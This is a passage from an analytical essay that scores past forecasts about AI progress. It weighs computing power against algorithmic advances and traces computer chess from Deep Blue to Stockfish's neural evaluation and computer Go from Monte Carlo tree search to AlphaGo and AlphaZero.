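In the 1998 paper Moravec also explained why AI had moved so slowly. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers used the gains to get cheaper machines and more of them. A typical AI program ran at about a million instructions a second in 1990, the same as in 1960. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines. Chess programs improved steadily throughout the period. This supports his case, although chess also attracted unusually talented programmers.

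By 1998 Moravec had also changed his mind about what the extra power was for. The 1976 essay is about brute force and scarcely mentions programs that learn. In 1998 he observed that the best programs on slow computers were hand-crafted, but that faster computers could weigh so many possibilities that learning set a program's parameters better than overworked programmers did. Programs for reading printed text had already switched to learning. He expected large computers to do the training and manufacturers to copy the results into many smaller machines. This is much closer to Sutton's argument than anything Moravec wrote in 1976.

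### Computing power and performance in five fields

Moravec's history shows AI improving as computers got faster, but it doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from the computers. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure this for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They collected records of the performance and computing power of systems in each field, then fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power. The slope is the improvement associated with a tenfold increase in computing power.

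| Field | Observations | Improvement with ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | Error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | Drilling success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

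In each field, steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power. Elo points measure playing strength. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a gain of 1,000 points takes about 14,000 times more computing power. Thompson and colleagues conclude that progress in such fields will become very expensive if computing stops getting cheaper.

The scale partly determines how steep this looks. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means a player should score about ten times as much as its opponent. The 242 points gained from ten times the computing power multiply a program's odds by about four, which makes the return look larger. The weather result doesn't have this complication, since a degree is the same size everywhere on the scale.

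The shares in the last column need more caution, because computing power and programming skill both grew over the same decades. When two causes rise together and only one is measured, a straight-line fit will attribute most of their combined effect to the measured one. The chess figure leaves only 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. Yet Thompson and colleagues also cite a study that found a modern chess program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. Better software must therefore have contributed a great deal.

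Thompson and colleagues recognise that data of this kind cannot normally establish causes. They defend their causal language by citing experiments in each field. Weather forecasters, for example, can test the value of a faster computer by running their current one for twice as long. Such experiments show that more computing power helps, but not that it caused 88% or 94% of past progress.

Some of the data are also thin. About 200 papers on protein folding yielded only five usable figures for computing power. In oil exploration, the researchers had planned to study four companies but kept only BP, because two of the others had too few data points and the researchers distrusted the third's records. They did remove the time trend from BP's results, since the easy oil was found first.

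The study supports Moravec's claim about computing power better than it supports Sutton's claim about hand-built knowledge. The weather and oil programs it covers use faster computers to solve equations that physicists wrote down, so in those fields computing power made human knowledge more useful instead of replacing it.

### Better algorithms or more compute?

Language models allow a more detailed test because researchers can compare hundreds of systems on the same exam. They usually define algorithmic progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given score. A new method that reaches the old score with a third of the compute counts as a threefold gain. Many studies also count better training data as algorithmic progress.

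In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, to its training compute, release period and developer. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. Training compute at the frontier had grown about 5,000-fold, while the advances that developers shared had reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.5.

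Methods mattered more for smaller models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold over the period. Even within one company, some models used compute over 40 times more efficiently than others. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in scores. A company can therefore gain a lot from better methods if it wants a cheap and adequate model, though it needs more compute to build the best model in the world.

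Mertens and colleagues control for release dates, which Thompson's earlier study of five fields mostly did not. But they assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that for some of the most important methods, this proportion changes with the model's size.

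They began with an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, they trained small models with and without particular innovations. The innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total, and adding published estimates for the others brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

Most of the missing gain seemed to come from the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading older design, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A simple formula describes the pattern. If the old design's error falls in proportion to 1/Cᵐ and the new one's to 1/Cⁿ, where C is training compute, then the compute saved by using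 the new one grows in proportion to C^(n/m − 1). If n equals m, the saving is the same at every size. If n is a quarter larger than m, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the saving almost six times larger.

When the researchers extended their measurements to the compute budgets of 2023, they found a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and amount of training text accounted for another factor of 3.7. Together these two changes made up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both helped developers with large computers much more than those with small ones.

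This makes it hard to say what share of progress came from compute and what share from ideas. The transformer would have been a modest improvement without large computers, and those computers would have achieved much less without it. The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger modern models, with no new inventions along the way, would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers.

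The main weakness of Gundlach and colleagues' result is how far it extrapolates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, while the conclusions extend to models trained with about a million times more. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their totals are sensitive to small errors in the slopes, and that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTMs.

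Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, reviewed studies that put the annual saving between 1.1-fold and 300-fold. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) gives one reason for the disagreement. Firms with the most data tend to have the best algorithms, so a study that assumes everyone's algorithms are equally good at a given date can be badly wrong. Whitfill roughly estimates that one such study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated savings of about four- to eightfold a year, but had too little data to test whether the savings depended on scale.

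Some of what these studies call algorithmic progress is better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on each combination of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two. They warn against concluding that design mattered little, because much of the design work made very large training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't show up in small models. They also suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models.

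If algorithms and compute depend on each other this closely, progress could slow when compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. If compute is fixed in that case, performance eventually stops improving, though researchers might respond by looking for methods that suit small training runs. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated AI doing more and more AI research while compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency improves, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli's model doesn't limit progress by the compute needed for training and experiments, so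 it cannot rule out the kind of slowdown that Gundlach and colleagues describe.

### Verdict

| Mark | Moravec in 1976 | Moravec in 1998 | McCarthy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Full | Full | None |
| Date | None | Full | No date given |
| Mechanism | Half | Full | Half |
| Generality | Half | Half | Half |

The systems that have come closest to human vision and language use enormously more computing power than a PDP-10 had. McCarthy said only that the computers of the time could do the job if someone programmed them well enough. Failure can't strictly disprove that, but in fifty years nobody has come close to doing it on one.

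Moravec's 1976 forecast gets no credit for its date. He allowed ten years for the hardware, and half credit would have required it by 1991, but in 1990 a million dollars still bought only about a thousandth of the power he had specified. His 1998 forecast gets full credit for the hardware if we count the low-precision operations that neural networks use. He separately forecast that robots would begin to rival human intelligence by 2050, which is still in the future.

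Moravec was right in 1976 that computing power was necessary, but AI also needed learning and new designs such as the transformer, so McCarthy was right that the ideas of the day were not enough. McCarthy was only half right, because he treated the extra power as a possible short cut rather than a requirement. His figure of a billion was also closer than Moravec's million to what training needed. Training a language model on the 2023 budget that Gundlach and colleagues use takes about 1.3 × 10²² operations. A computer a million times faster than a PDP-10 would need about 400 years for this, and one a billion times faster would need five months. Moravec's estimate was for running a mind, not training one, and by 1998 he had recognised that training would need much larger machines.

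The winning systems get half credit for generality. Language models learn most of what they know, but people designed the transformer's structure and chose and filtered the training text.

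## Chess: from brute-force search to learned evaluation

In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted, on little evidence, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In the speech, which Conversable Economist reproduces, he mentioned one program that played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and several that knew "the rudiments of chess". In 1967, the year of his deadline, MacHack IV became the first program to play in a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four, according to Thompson and colleagues. IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to win a match against the reigning champion when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after Simon's prediction.

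Simon never disowned the forecast. In the email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called his 1957 predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. But his reasons were about programs that imitate human problem solving, and Deep Blue worked very differently.

### Selective and brute-force search

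A chess program needs a search, which tries out sequences of moves, and an evaluation function, which scores the position at the end of each sequence. Early researchers disagreed mainly about the search. Many of them came from psychology or AI and wanted programs to examine only the lines that a thoughtful human would consider, an approach called selective search. A position usually has about 35 legal moves, so a program that looks four plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side) has about 1.5 million positions to score. If rules of thumb cut the choice to seven moves each time, it has only 2,401.

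Brute-force search considers every move. An invented example shows why this can be worth the extra computation. The program has three moves, and its opponent has three replies to each. Scores are in pawns, and higher scores are better for the program.

| Program's move | Scores after the opponent's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +5, +4 | +3 |
| B | +1, +6, +2 | +1 |
| C | +7, +2, +4 | +2 |

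The opponent will choose the lowest score in each row, so the program should play A. If a selective program rules out the second reply to C as pointless, it values C at +4, plays it and ends up with +2. Strong players avoid such oversights by recognising patterns, but researchers could not turn that skill into reliable rules. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, wrote in IEEE Spectrum that selective search had kept every program at or below the level of a typical keen tournament player until the late 1970s.

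Alpha-beta pruning lets a brute-force search choose the same move with much less computation. In the example, the program scores all three replies to A, which gives A a value of +3. The first reply to B gives +1, so B can't be worth more than +1, and the program skips the other two replies. It drops C after the second reply, so it scores six positions instead of nine. If it had scored the +2 reply to C first, it would have needed only five. Programmers therefore try to make the program examine the strongest moves first.

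With good move ordering, alpha-beta search examines roughly the square root of the full number of positions. By Hsu's figures, this reduces a 12-ply search from about 10¹⁹ positions to about 4 billion. At 200 million positions a second, the full search would take about 1,500 years and the reduced search about 20 seconds.

Alpha-beta pruning weakens Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument that knowledge may reduce the exponent while speed cannot. It halves the exponent but contains no chess knowledge, since it works for any game in which two players take turns and one's gain is the other's loss. A computer a thousand times faster can search slightly less than two plies deeper without pruning, and nearly four plies deeper with ideal pruning. The Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon* lists Newell and Simon among several people who invented the method independently, so the leading advocates of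 human-like chess programs also helped make brute force practical.

### What one more ply was worth

Chess 4.x, which David Slate and Larry Atkins wrote in a series of versions at Northwestern University, was the program that changed most researchers' minds. They believed it played at Class C level (1400 to 1600 on the US Chess Federation's scale). When they moved it to a supercomputer, it won a tournament among Class A players (1800 to 2000), who would normally beat a Class C player nine times out of ten. The chess master David Levy, whom Thompson and colleagues quote, saw no point in playing a formal challenge match against any program until 1977, when Chess 4.5 began doing well.

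The supercomputer had only let the program look slightly further ahead. Hsu writes in IEEE Spectrum that, in later measurements, one extra ply added 200 to 300 rating points, enough to win about four games in five. Brute-force programs were also easier to write and had fewer bugs and blind spots. Above all, they improved measurably on faster computers, which selective programs had not done.

These figures can be used to estimate when a computer would beat the champion. A champion was rated about 2900, some 1,400 points above Class C, so a program would have to search five to seven plies deeper. With alpha-beta pruning, each ply multiplies the work by about six, so closing the gap would take a computer between 9,000 and 340,000 times faster. If the price of computing fell tenfold every five years, as Moravec believed, that would take 20 to 28 years from 1977, and the champion would lose between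 1997 and 2005.

The estimate benefits from hindsight, because it uses measurements made later. It also depends heavily on how many rating points are gained from greater speed. The Deep Blue team planned on about 200 points for each tenfold increase, which would put the date at about 2012. That error of fifteen years would still be half of Simon's thirty. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, brute force had changed much of computer chess from a problem requiring insight to one requiring grind.

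### Deep Blue and Sutton's account of it

Deep Blue, the most famous brute-force chess program, ran on a 30-node IBM supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, 16 in each node. Each chip could search up to 2.5 million positions a second. Together they could in theory have searched more than a billion, but delays in communication and in sharing out the work held the average to about 200 million. The search was partly selective, typically reaching 12 plies ahead in every line and 40 or more in lines selected for closer study.

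Deep Blue's evaluation function counted pieces, with a pawn worth one point and a knight or bishop three, then added points for positional factors that the team had chosen with grandmasters' help. Nielsen puts the number of features at roughly 8,000, many of them based on experts' analysis of games that earlier versions had lost. One feature concerned rooks, which are stronger on an open file (a column of the board with no pawns in the way). If the pawn in front of a rook could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the file, the function gave the rook about half the open-file bonus. The team considered this feature critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

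Sutton says that Kasparov lost to "massive, deep search", and Hsu's explanation partly supports him. Hsu thought Deep Blue's evaluation function judged a single position no better than a middling amateur would, and that the machine won by judging 200 million positions a second. Researchers who preferred selective search also used hand-written evaluation functions, so the dispute was over whether a program should search like a human, not over whether to use that kind of chess knowledge. Deep Blue's success counts strongly against the view that programs should search like humans.

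The history of the design fits Sutton's essay less well, because the team put more human knowledge into the machine as it got faster. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalled that the team at first emphasised speed. One of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, an earlier special-purpose chess computer, were made a thousand times faster. By the time the team presented the Deep Blue chip at the Hot Chips conference, it called chip speed "secondary" in its slides. It now aimed to put on the chip every evaluation term found in chess books, along with terms to deal with every known weakness of chess computers. The designers also left room for external hardware to handle new weaknesses as they appeared.

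Sutton warns that hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a program and make it harder to speed up. Deep Blue's team avoided much of that problem by building the knowledge into circuits, which could calculate many terms at once. But the chips and the evaluation function could only be used for chess, and critics complained at the time that IBM had tailored its methods to one narrow problem. Most of what IBM built around the general method of alpha-beta search was specific to chess. Nielsen's description of Deep Blue as a hybrid of search and expert knowledge is more accurate than Sutton's.

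### How learning replaced the hand-written evaluation

For two decades after Deep Blue, the strongest programs still combined alpha-beta search with an evaluation function written by people. Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, became the best of them. When Sutton published his essay in March 2019, Stockfish had just won season 14 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main contest between chess programs, and its evaluation function was still hand-written. Its later development is therefore a test of Sutton's forecast, though an easier one than it would have been before DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by self-play in 2017.

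Stockfish's challenger was Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that copied AlphaZero's approach. The two programs were close for over a year. The list of past results in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* shows Stockfish beating Leela in season 14 by ten wins to nine, with 81 draws. Stockfish did not win seasons 15 or 17, but it won season 18 in mid-2020 by 23 wins to 16. *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020) reports a Leela victory from the same year. No single match dates the point at which learned evaluation overtook hand-written evaluation, but these results place it in 2019 or 2020.

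On 6 August 2020 the Stockfish developers added a small neural network based on a design from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The old evaluation scored positions using concepts that experts had written into it, while the network used basic inputs, such as where the pieces stood, and had learned from the scores that moderately deep searches gave to millions of positions. Most of these inputs stay the same after a typical move, so the program can update only part of the calculation. This made the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor inside an alpha-beta search.

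In a test of 60,000 games, the Stockfish version with the neural network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 rating points. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, noted that the new version searched half as many positions per second as the old one. Its better evaluation of each position therefore more than made up for the lost speed.

The hand-written evaluation at first influenced the network indirectly. The early training scores came from searches that used the old evaluation, so the network partly learned to predict the results of combining hand-built knowledge with deeper search. The old code also remained in the program for a time. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, after a change later in August 2020 the program used the network only when the two sides had fairly equal material, and the faster hand-written function otherwise. This gained about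 20 points.

In July 2023 Stockfish's developers deleted the old evaluation, which made up roughly a quarter of the engine's code. In a note that appears in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, they called it probably the best of its kind. They had kept it through five releases in the hope that it would suggest new inputs for the network, but it never did. Removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by about two points, because it had still been useful for quickly judging positions that were nearly decided. In version 16.1, the first release without it, the team gave that job to a second, smaller network.

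*SF wiki exploration*, which quotes the project's own documentation, puts Stockfish's old evaluation about 250 rating points behind the network, a gap at which the weaker side can expect about 20% of the available score. A user named Ben Krik ran Stockfish 16 with the network removed and reported in the forum discussion *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* that it still ranked among the top 15 or so programs. The developers had stopped improving the old evaluation once the network arrived, so much of the growth in the gap since 2020 reflects their decision to work on the network instead.

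### What people still design

Stockfish's network learns to judge positions, but people still design the search rules that determine which moves the program examines first, which lines it extends and which it abandons early. One widely used rule, null-move pruning, tests what happens if a player passes instead of moving. If the player's position still looks good after a shallow search, the program stops examining that line. Hsu estimated in IEEE Spectrum that using this rule repeatedly with alpha-beta pruning reduces the choices at each turn to about the fourth root of their number. With 35 possible moves, each extra ply then multiplies the work by about 2.4, instead of about six with alpha-beta pruning alone.

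Unlike alpha-beta pruning, null-move pruning can cause mistakes. It assumes that a player's best move is at least as good as passing, but in some positions a player loses only because passing is illegal and they have to move. Programmers need to know about such positions to limit these mistakes, so they add exceptions for chess to a fairly general search rule.

People have also resumed adding chess knowledge to the network's inputs. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, has inputs for which pieces threaten which others. A network could in principle work this out from the positions of the pieces, but one that has to score millions of positions a second has little capacity to spare. The Stockfish team reported a gain of up to 46 points over version 17, which includes the effect of improvements to the search. In September, version 19 dropped some redundant threat inputs, added inputs that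 describe pairs of pawns, and gained up to 44 more points. The network still learns what these features are worth, but the amount of built-in structure has risen since the hand-written evaluation was removed, which is the opposite of what Sutton's advice would suggest.

Most changes to Stockfish have to pass a test before the developers accept them. Volunteers lend their computers to a system called Fishtest, which plays the changed program against the existing one. *Stockfish (chess)* gives the total by June 2026 as over 10 billion games and 20,200 years of processor time, or about a minute of processor time per game. Testing takes many games because the differences in playing strength are small. Even 100,000 games could measure the loss from deleting the old evaluation only to within about one point either way. Fishtest is itself close to a general method, because it uses a huge amount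 of computation to select among people's ideas, and the same procedure could improve a program for almost any game.

Today's Stockfish can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, only about two and a half times as many as Deep Blue. Yet it beats any human even on an old or cheap computer. Most of its advantage over Deep Blue must come from judging positions better and choosing more carefully which ones to search. Faster hardware also made the training and the billions of test games possible.

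### How the best programs compare

Stockfish won its twelfth TCEC season in a row in April 2026, beating a newcomer called Reckless by 59 to 41. Leela Chess Zero scored between 41.5 and 48 out of 100 in its last six finals (Blass, 2026, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*). Its most recent score, 42.5, corresponds to a deficit of about 50 rating points. Leela does sometimes finish ahead of Stockfish. It won TCEC Swiss 7, one point above Stockfish 17 (Chessdom, *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7*).

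Leela is more general than Stockfish, because it learns from its own games both how good a position is and which moves to examine. Its losses to Stockfish aren't clear evidence for hand-built knowledge, because the two programs run on different kinds of hardware and the matches don't show which makes better use of the same amount of compute. Stockfish also depends on what Leela has learned, since the Stockfish team trained version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a Leela network. Stockfish, the strongest chess program in the world, therefore combines knowledge that Leela acquired through self-play with a search that people refined by trial and error.

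### Verdict

Simon's forecast is best judged against Deep Blue, the machine that fulfilled it. Sutton's claim has two columns because the answer changed between 1997 and 2026.

| Mark | Simon, judged on Deep Blue | Sutton, judged on Deep Blue | Sutton, judged on Stockfish in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Full | Half | Full |
| Date | None | No date given | No date given |
| Mechanism | None | Half | Full |
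| Generality | None | None | Half |

Simon was right that a computer would beat the champion, but he gets no credit for the date, because even half credit required a win by 1972. He also gets none for the mechanism, because he expected highly selective, human-like search. Deep Blue's evaluation function did contain thousands of rules of thumb from human experts, but these don't earn his approach half credit, because the brute-force side had always accepted evaluation functions of that kind.

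Sutton gets only half credit for outcome and mechanism on Deep Blue, and none for generality, because its search won in combination with a large hand-written evaluation. Stockfish is much better evidence for him. Its developers had what was probably the best hand-written evaluation in the world, kept it for three years in case it proved useful, and then deleted it with almost no loss of playing strength. Sutton gets only half credit for generality here because people still design the search rules and input features.

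## Go: a forecast with the right date and the wrong method

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, The New York Times explained why nobody should expect a computer to beat a Go champion soon. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A player has about 200 possible moves on an average turn, so four moves can lead to 1.6 billion positions, compared with 1.5 million in chess. The newspaper estimated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead, even with pruning.

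Judging the resulting positions was harder still. In chess, adding up the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. In Go, a large group of stones may already be dead, meaning its owner can't save it from capture, and a single stone can decide whether it is. David Fotland tried to build this judgement by hand into his program, The Many Faces of Go. It recognised about 1,100 patterns of stones and used about 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group, to narrow its choice to five or ten moves.

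In the same article, Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go. He said a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of study. That was good evidence of how weak the programs were, but little evidence of how fast they would improve.

### Hsu's calculation

Ten years later Feng-hsiung Hsu argued in IEEE Spectrum that Go programmers were repeating an old mistake of chess researchers by dismissing brute force. He predicted that a machine based on Deep Blue's method would reach world-champion strength within ten years. ChessBase's *Forget chess* had made a similar forecast in 2002, expecting number-crunching to succeed at Go before anyone learned to simulate human intuition.

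Hsu thought pruning could deal with the number of possible moves in Go. He estimated that alpha-beta and repeated null-move pruning would together reduce Go's 200 moves per turn to about 3.8, fewer than the six or so that Deep Blue had to consider with alpha-beta pruning alone. Null-move pruning also seemed safer in Go than in chess, because Go allows passing. By this reasoning, a machine no faster than Deep Blue could look 12 plies ahead in Go.

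The machine would still have to judge the positions it reached. Finding out whether one group lives or dies can require searching 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions, and a game may have more than ten such fights at once. If they all affect one another, the number of positions to search could grow to a million to the tenth power. Hsu proposed storing the result of each local fight, along with a map of the points it depended on, and searching that fight again only when someone played on one of those points. He thought it conceivable that, with this caching, judging a whole position would require searching no more than 1,000 to 1,000,000 extra positions.

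Hardware had to supply the remaining factor of up to a million. Hsu estimated that one modern chip could be 100 times as fast as all of Deep Blue, that using 480 of them together would multiply the speed by another 100, and that ten years of Moore's law would multiply it by 100 again. The result would be more than 100 trillion positions a second, though his gut feeling was that one trillion would be enough.

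Hsu's date depended on both faster chips and a new caching method. His hardware estimates extended familiar trends, but the caching was untested. A similar method in chess had made the search three or four times smaller, but the extra bookkeeping had slowed the program by the same factor. Hsu had reason to expect better results in Go, because fights there tend to stay in one part of a large board.

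### The objection from Go programmers

Critics immediately challenged the method. The blog post *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* argued that deciding whether a group is alive can be as hard as the original problem, and that fights affect their surroundings too much for their results to be simply cached. Shriver (2007), in *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*, asked for comments on a mailing list for Go programmers, and two programmers said that they had already tried null-move pruning. With it, Erik van der Werf's program searched far fewer positions but consistently played worse, and Magnus Persson's searched deeper but got no stronger. Threats in Go often take many moves to develop, so the shallow search used in null-move pruning misses them.

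Several critics preferred Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many partly random games from it. Hsu had mentioned Monte Carlo methods but had a hunch that they would play no significant role in beating the best humans on the full board. Don Dailey, one of the programmers on the list, thought they were the most probable way forward, but he expected a win over the top humans to take a few decades. He was closer than Hsu on the method and further off on the date.

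An anonymous reader discussing the IEEE Spectrum article on the website Slashdot came closer than either. The reader noted that Monte Carlo programs already played well on small 9-by-9 boards, and estimated that they would need about 32 times the computing power to play as well on the full board. That is five doublings, so the reader thought the programs might be challenging the masters within a decade.

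### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Bernd Brügmann had applied random simulation to Go as early as 1993, in *Monte Carlo Go*. The version that changed the field arrived in 2006 and combined simulation with a growing tree of stored positions. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* describes four steps, which the program repeats until it runs out of time:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising moves through the positions it has stored.
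2. When it reaches the edge of the stored tree, it plays quick, partly random moves for both sides until the game ends. This is called a playout.
3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every stored position it passed through.
4. It stores the first new position from the playout, so the tree grows by one.

The method needs no evaluation function, because the rules determine who has won a finished game. In the first step, programs commonly follow the move with the highest score W/N + k√(ln T / N). Here N is the number of playouts that began with the move, W is how many of them were wins, T is the total number of playouts from the position, and k is a constant the programmer sets. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that have seldom been tried. The following invented example uses k = 0.5.

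| Move | Playouts | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.84 |

The program tries C next, although A has won more often. If C loses its next two playouts, its score drops to 0.73 and the program returns to A. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most wins rather than the one with the best win rate. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explain that 65,000 wins in 100,000 playouts are a safer guide than 7 in 10.

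The search is selective, since most playouts go to a few good lines, but the program finds those lines without a Go expert's rules. The same method soon produced the best programs in several other board games and in contests where programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game. The strongest Go programs did use some human knowledge. MoGo, for example, picked its playout moves from a small set that matched expert patterns, and used statistics from expert games.

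Go programs improved quickly at first. Before 2006 the best programs, such as The Many Faces of Go, ranked at about 6 kyu on a popular Go server. A few years later a Monte Carlo program called Zen reached 4 dan, a gain of nine ranks, each worth roughly one extra stone at the start of a game. In 2008 MoGo needed nine extra stones to beat a professional. By 2014 Crazy Stone needed four against a top professional, but Schaeffer and colleagues reported that progress had slowed.

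### AlphaGo

The next gain came from learning. In December 2014, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, Aja Huang, David Silver and others reported on a 12-layer neural network trained to predict moves. It matched a Monte Carlo program that simulated a million positions per move.

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined such networks with Monte Carlo tree search. Silver and Hassabis (2016) describe two of them in *AlphaGo*. The policy network suggested likely moves. It learned from 30 million moves by human experts until it could predict the expert's choice 57% of the time (the previous record was 44%), then improved by playing against itself. The value network, trained on games of self-play, estimated who would win from a given position. The 2016 version averaged this estimate with the result of a fast playout.

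AlphaGo's policy network reduces the number of moves the search considers at each turn, and its value network reduces how far ahead the search has to look. This supports Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument that knowledge can shrink a search in ways that raw speed cannot, except that AlphaGo learned most of that knowledge.

AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against other leading programs. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, by three games to none. All three wins came before Hsu's deadline of October 2017, so his date was right even if the forecast is read as requiring a win over the top-ranked player.

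Hsu's forecast was much less accurate about the method. Silver and Hassabis write that Deep Blue searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo. If that means at least two thousand times more, and both machines spent a similar amount of time on each move, AlphaGo examined at most about 100,000 positions a second. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, shogi and Go, examined about 16,000 a second in Go.

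| Machine | Positions a second |
|---|---|
| Deep Blue, playing chess | 200 million |
| Hsu's proposed Go machine | More than 100 trillion |
| Hsu's gut feeling of what would be enough | 1 trillion |
| AlphaGo | At most about 100,000 |
| AlphaZero, playing Go | About 16,000 |

However, AlphaGo's success also depended on hardware. Thompson and colleagues estimate that it used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. Since it examined thousands of times fewer positions, it must have used at least 15 million times as much computing power on each one. The estimate is crude because it rests on assumptions about how to compare different kinds of processor, but it supports part of Hsu's analysis. He had expected that properly evaluating a Go position would take up to a million times as much computing power as evaluating a chess position. He was right that evaluation would use the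 extra power, but he thought the machine would evaluate positions by searching local fights.

### Learning "without human knowledge"

AlphaGo had trained on human games, and its designers had chosen some of its inputs, such as the number of empty points next to a group. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), used neither. It began with random play and within three days was strong enough to win 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

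AlphaGo Zero uses one network with two outputs: a probability *p* for each move, and a value *v* for the expected result. Before each move in self-play, a tree search guided by the network runs 1,600 simulations. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so its visit counts give improved probabilities, π. When the game ends with result *z* (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network to reduce

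(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty that discourages large internal numbers. The first term teaches the network to predict the winner, and the second teaches it to predict what the search would choose. The better network then guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from. The program no longer needs random playouts, because the value output replaces them.

"Without human knowledge" is accurate if it means without human games or strategy. But the designers still supplied several things.

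| Built into AlphaGo Zero | In AlphaZero |
|---|---|
| The rules, including legal moves and scoring | Kept, for each game |
| The fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing | Dropped |
| A convolutional network shaped like the 19-by-19 grid | Kept, with inputs and outputs fitted to each game |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Kept |

AlphaZero showed that a program can play Go well without being given the game's symmetries. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) contrasts it with earlier chess programs, which would take a lot of work to adapt to other problems. Chess and shogi lack Go's symmetries, so the designers left them out for all three games. AlphaZero still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero in 60 of 100 games, although it had far more hardware to train on.

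The tree search was much more important. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network played alone. Search contributed even to the lower rating, because the network had learned from games that used it.

### Marcus on innateness

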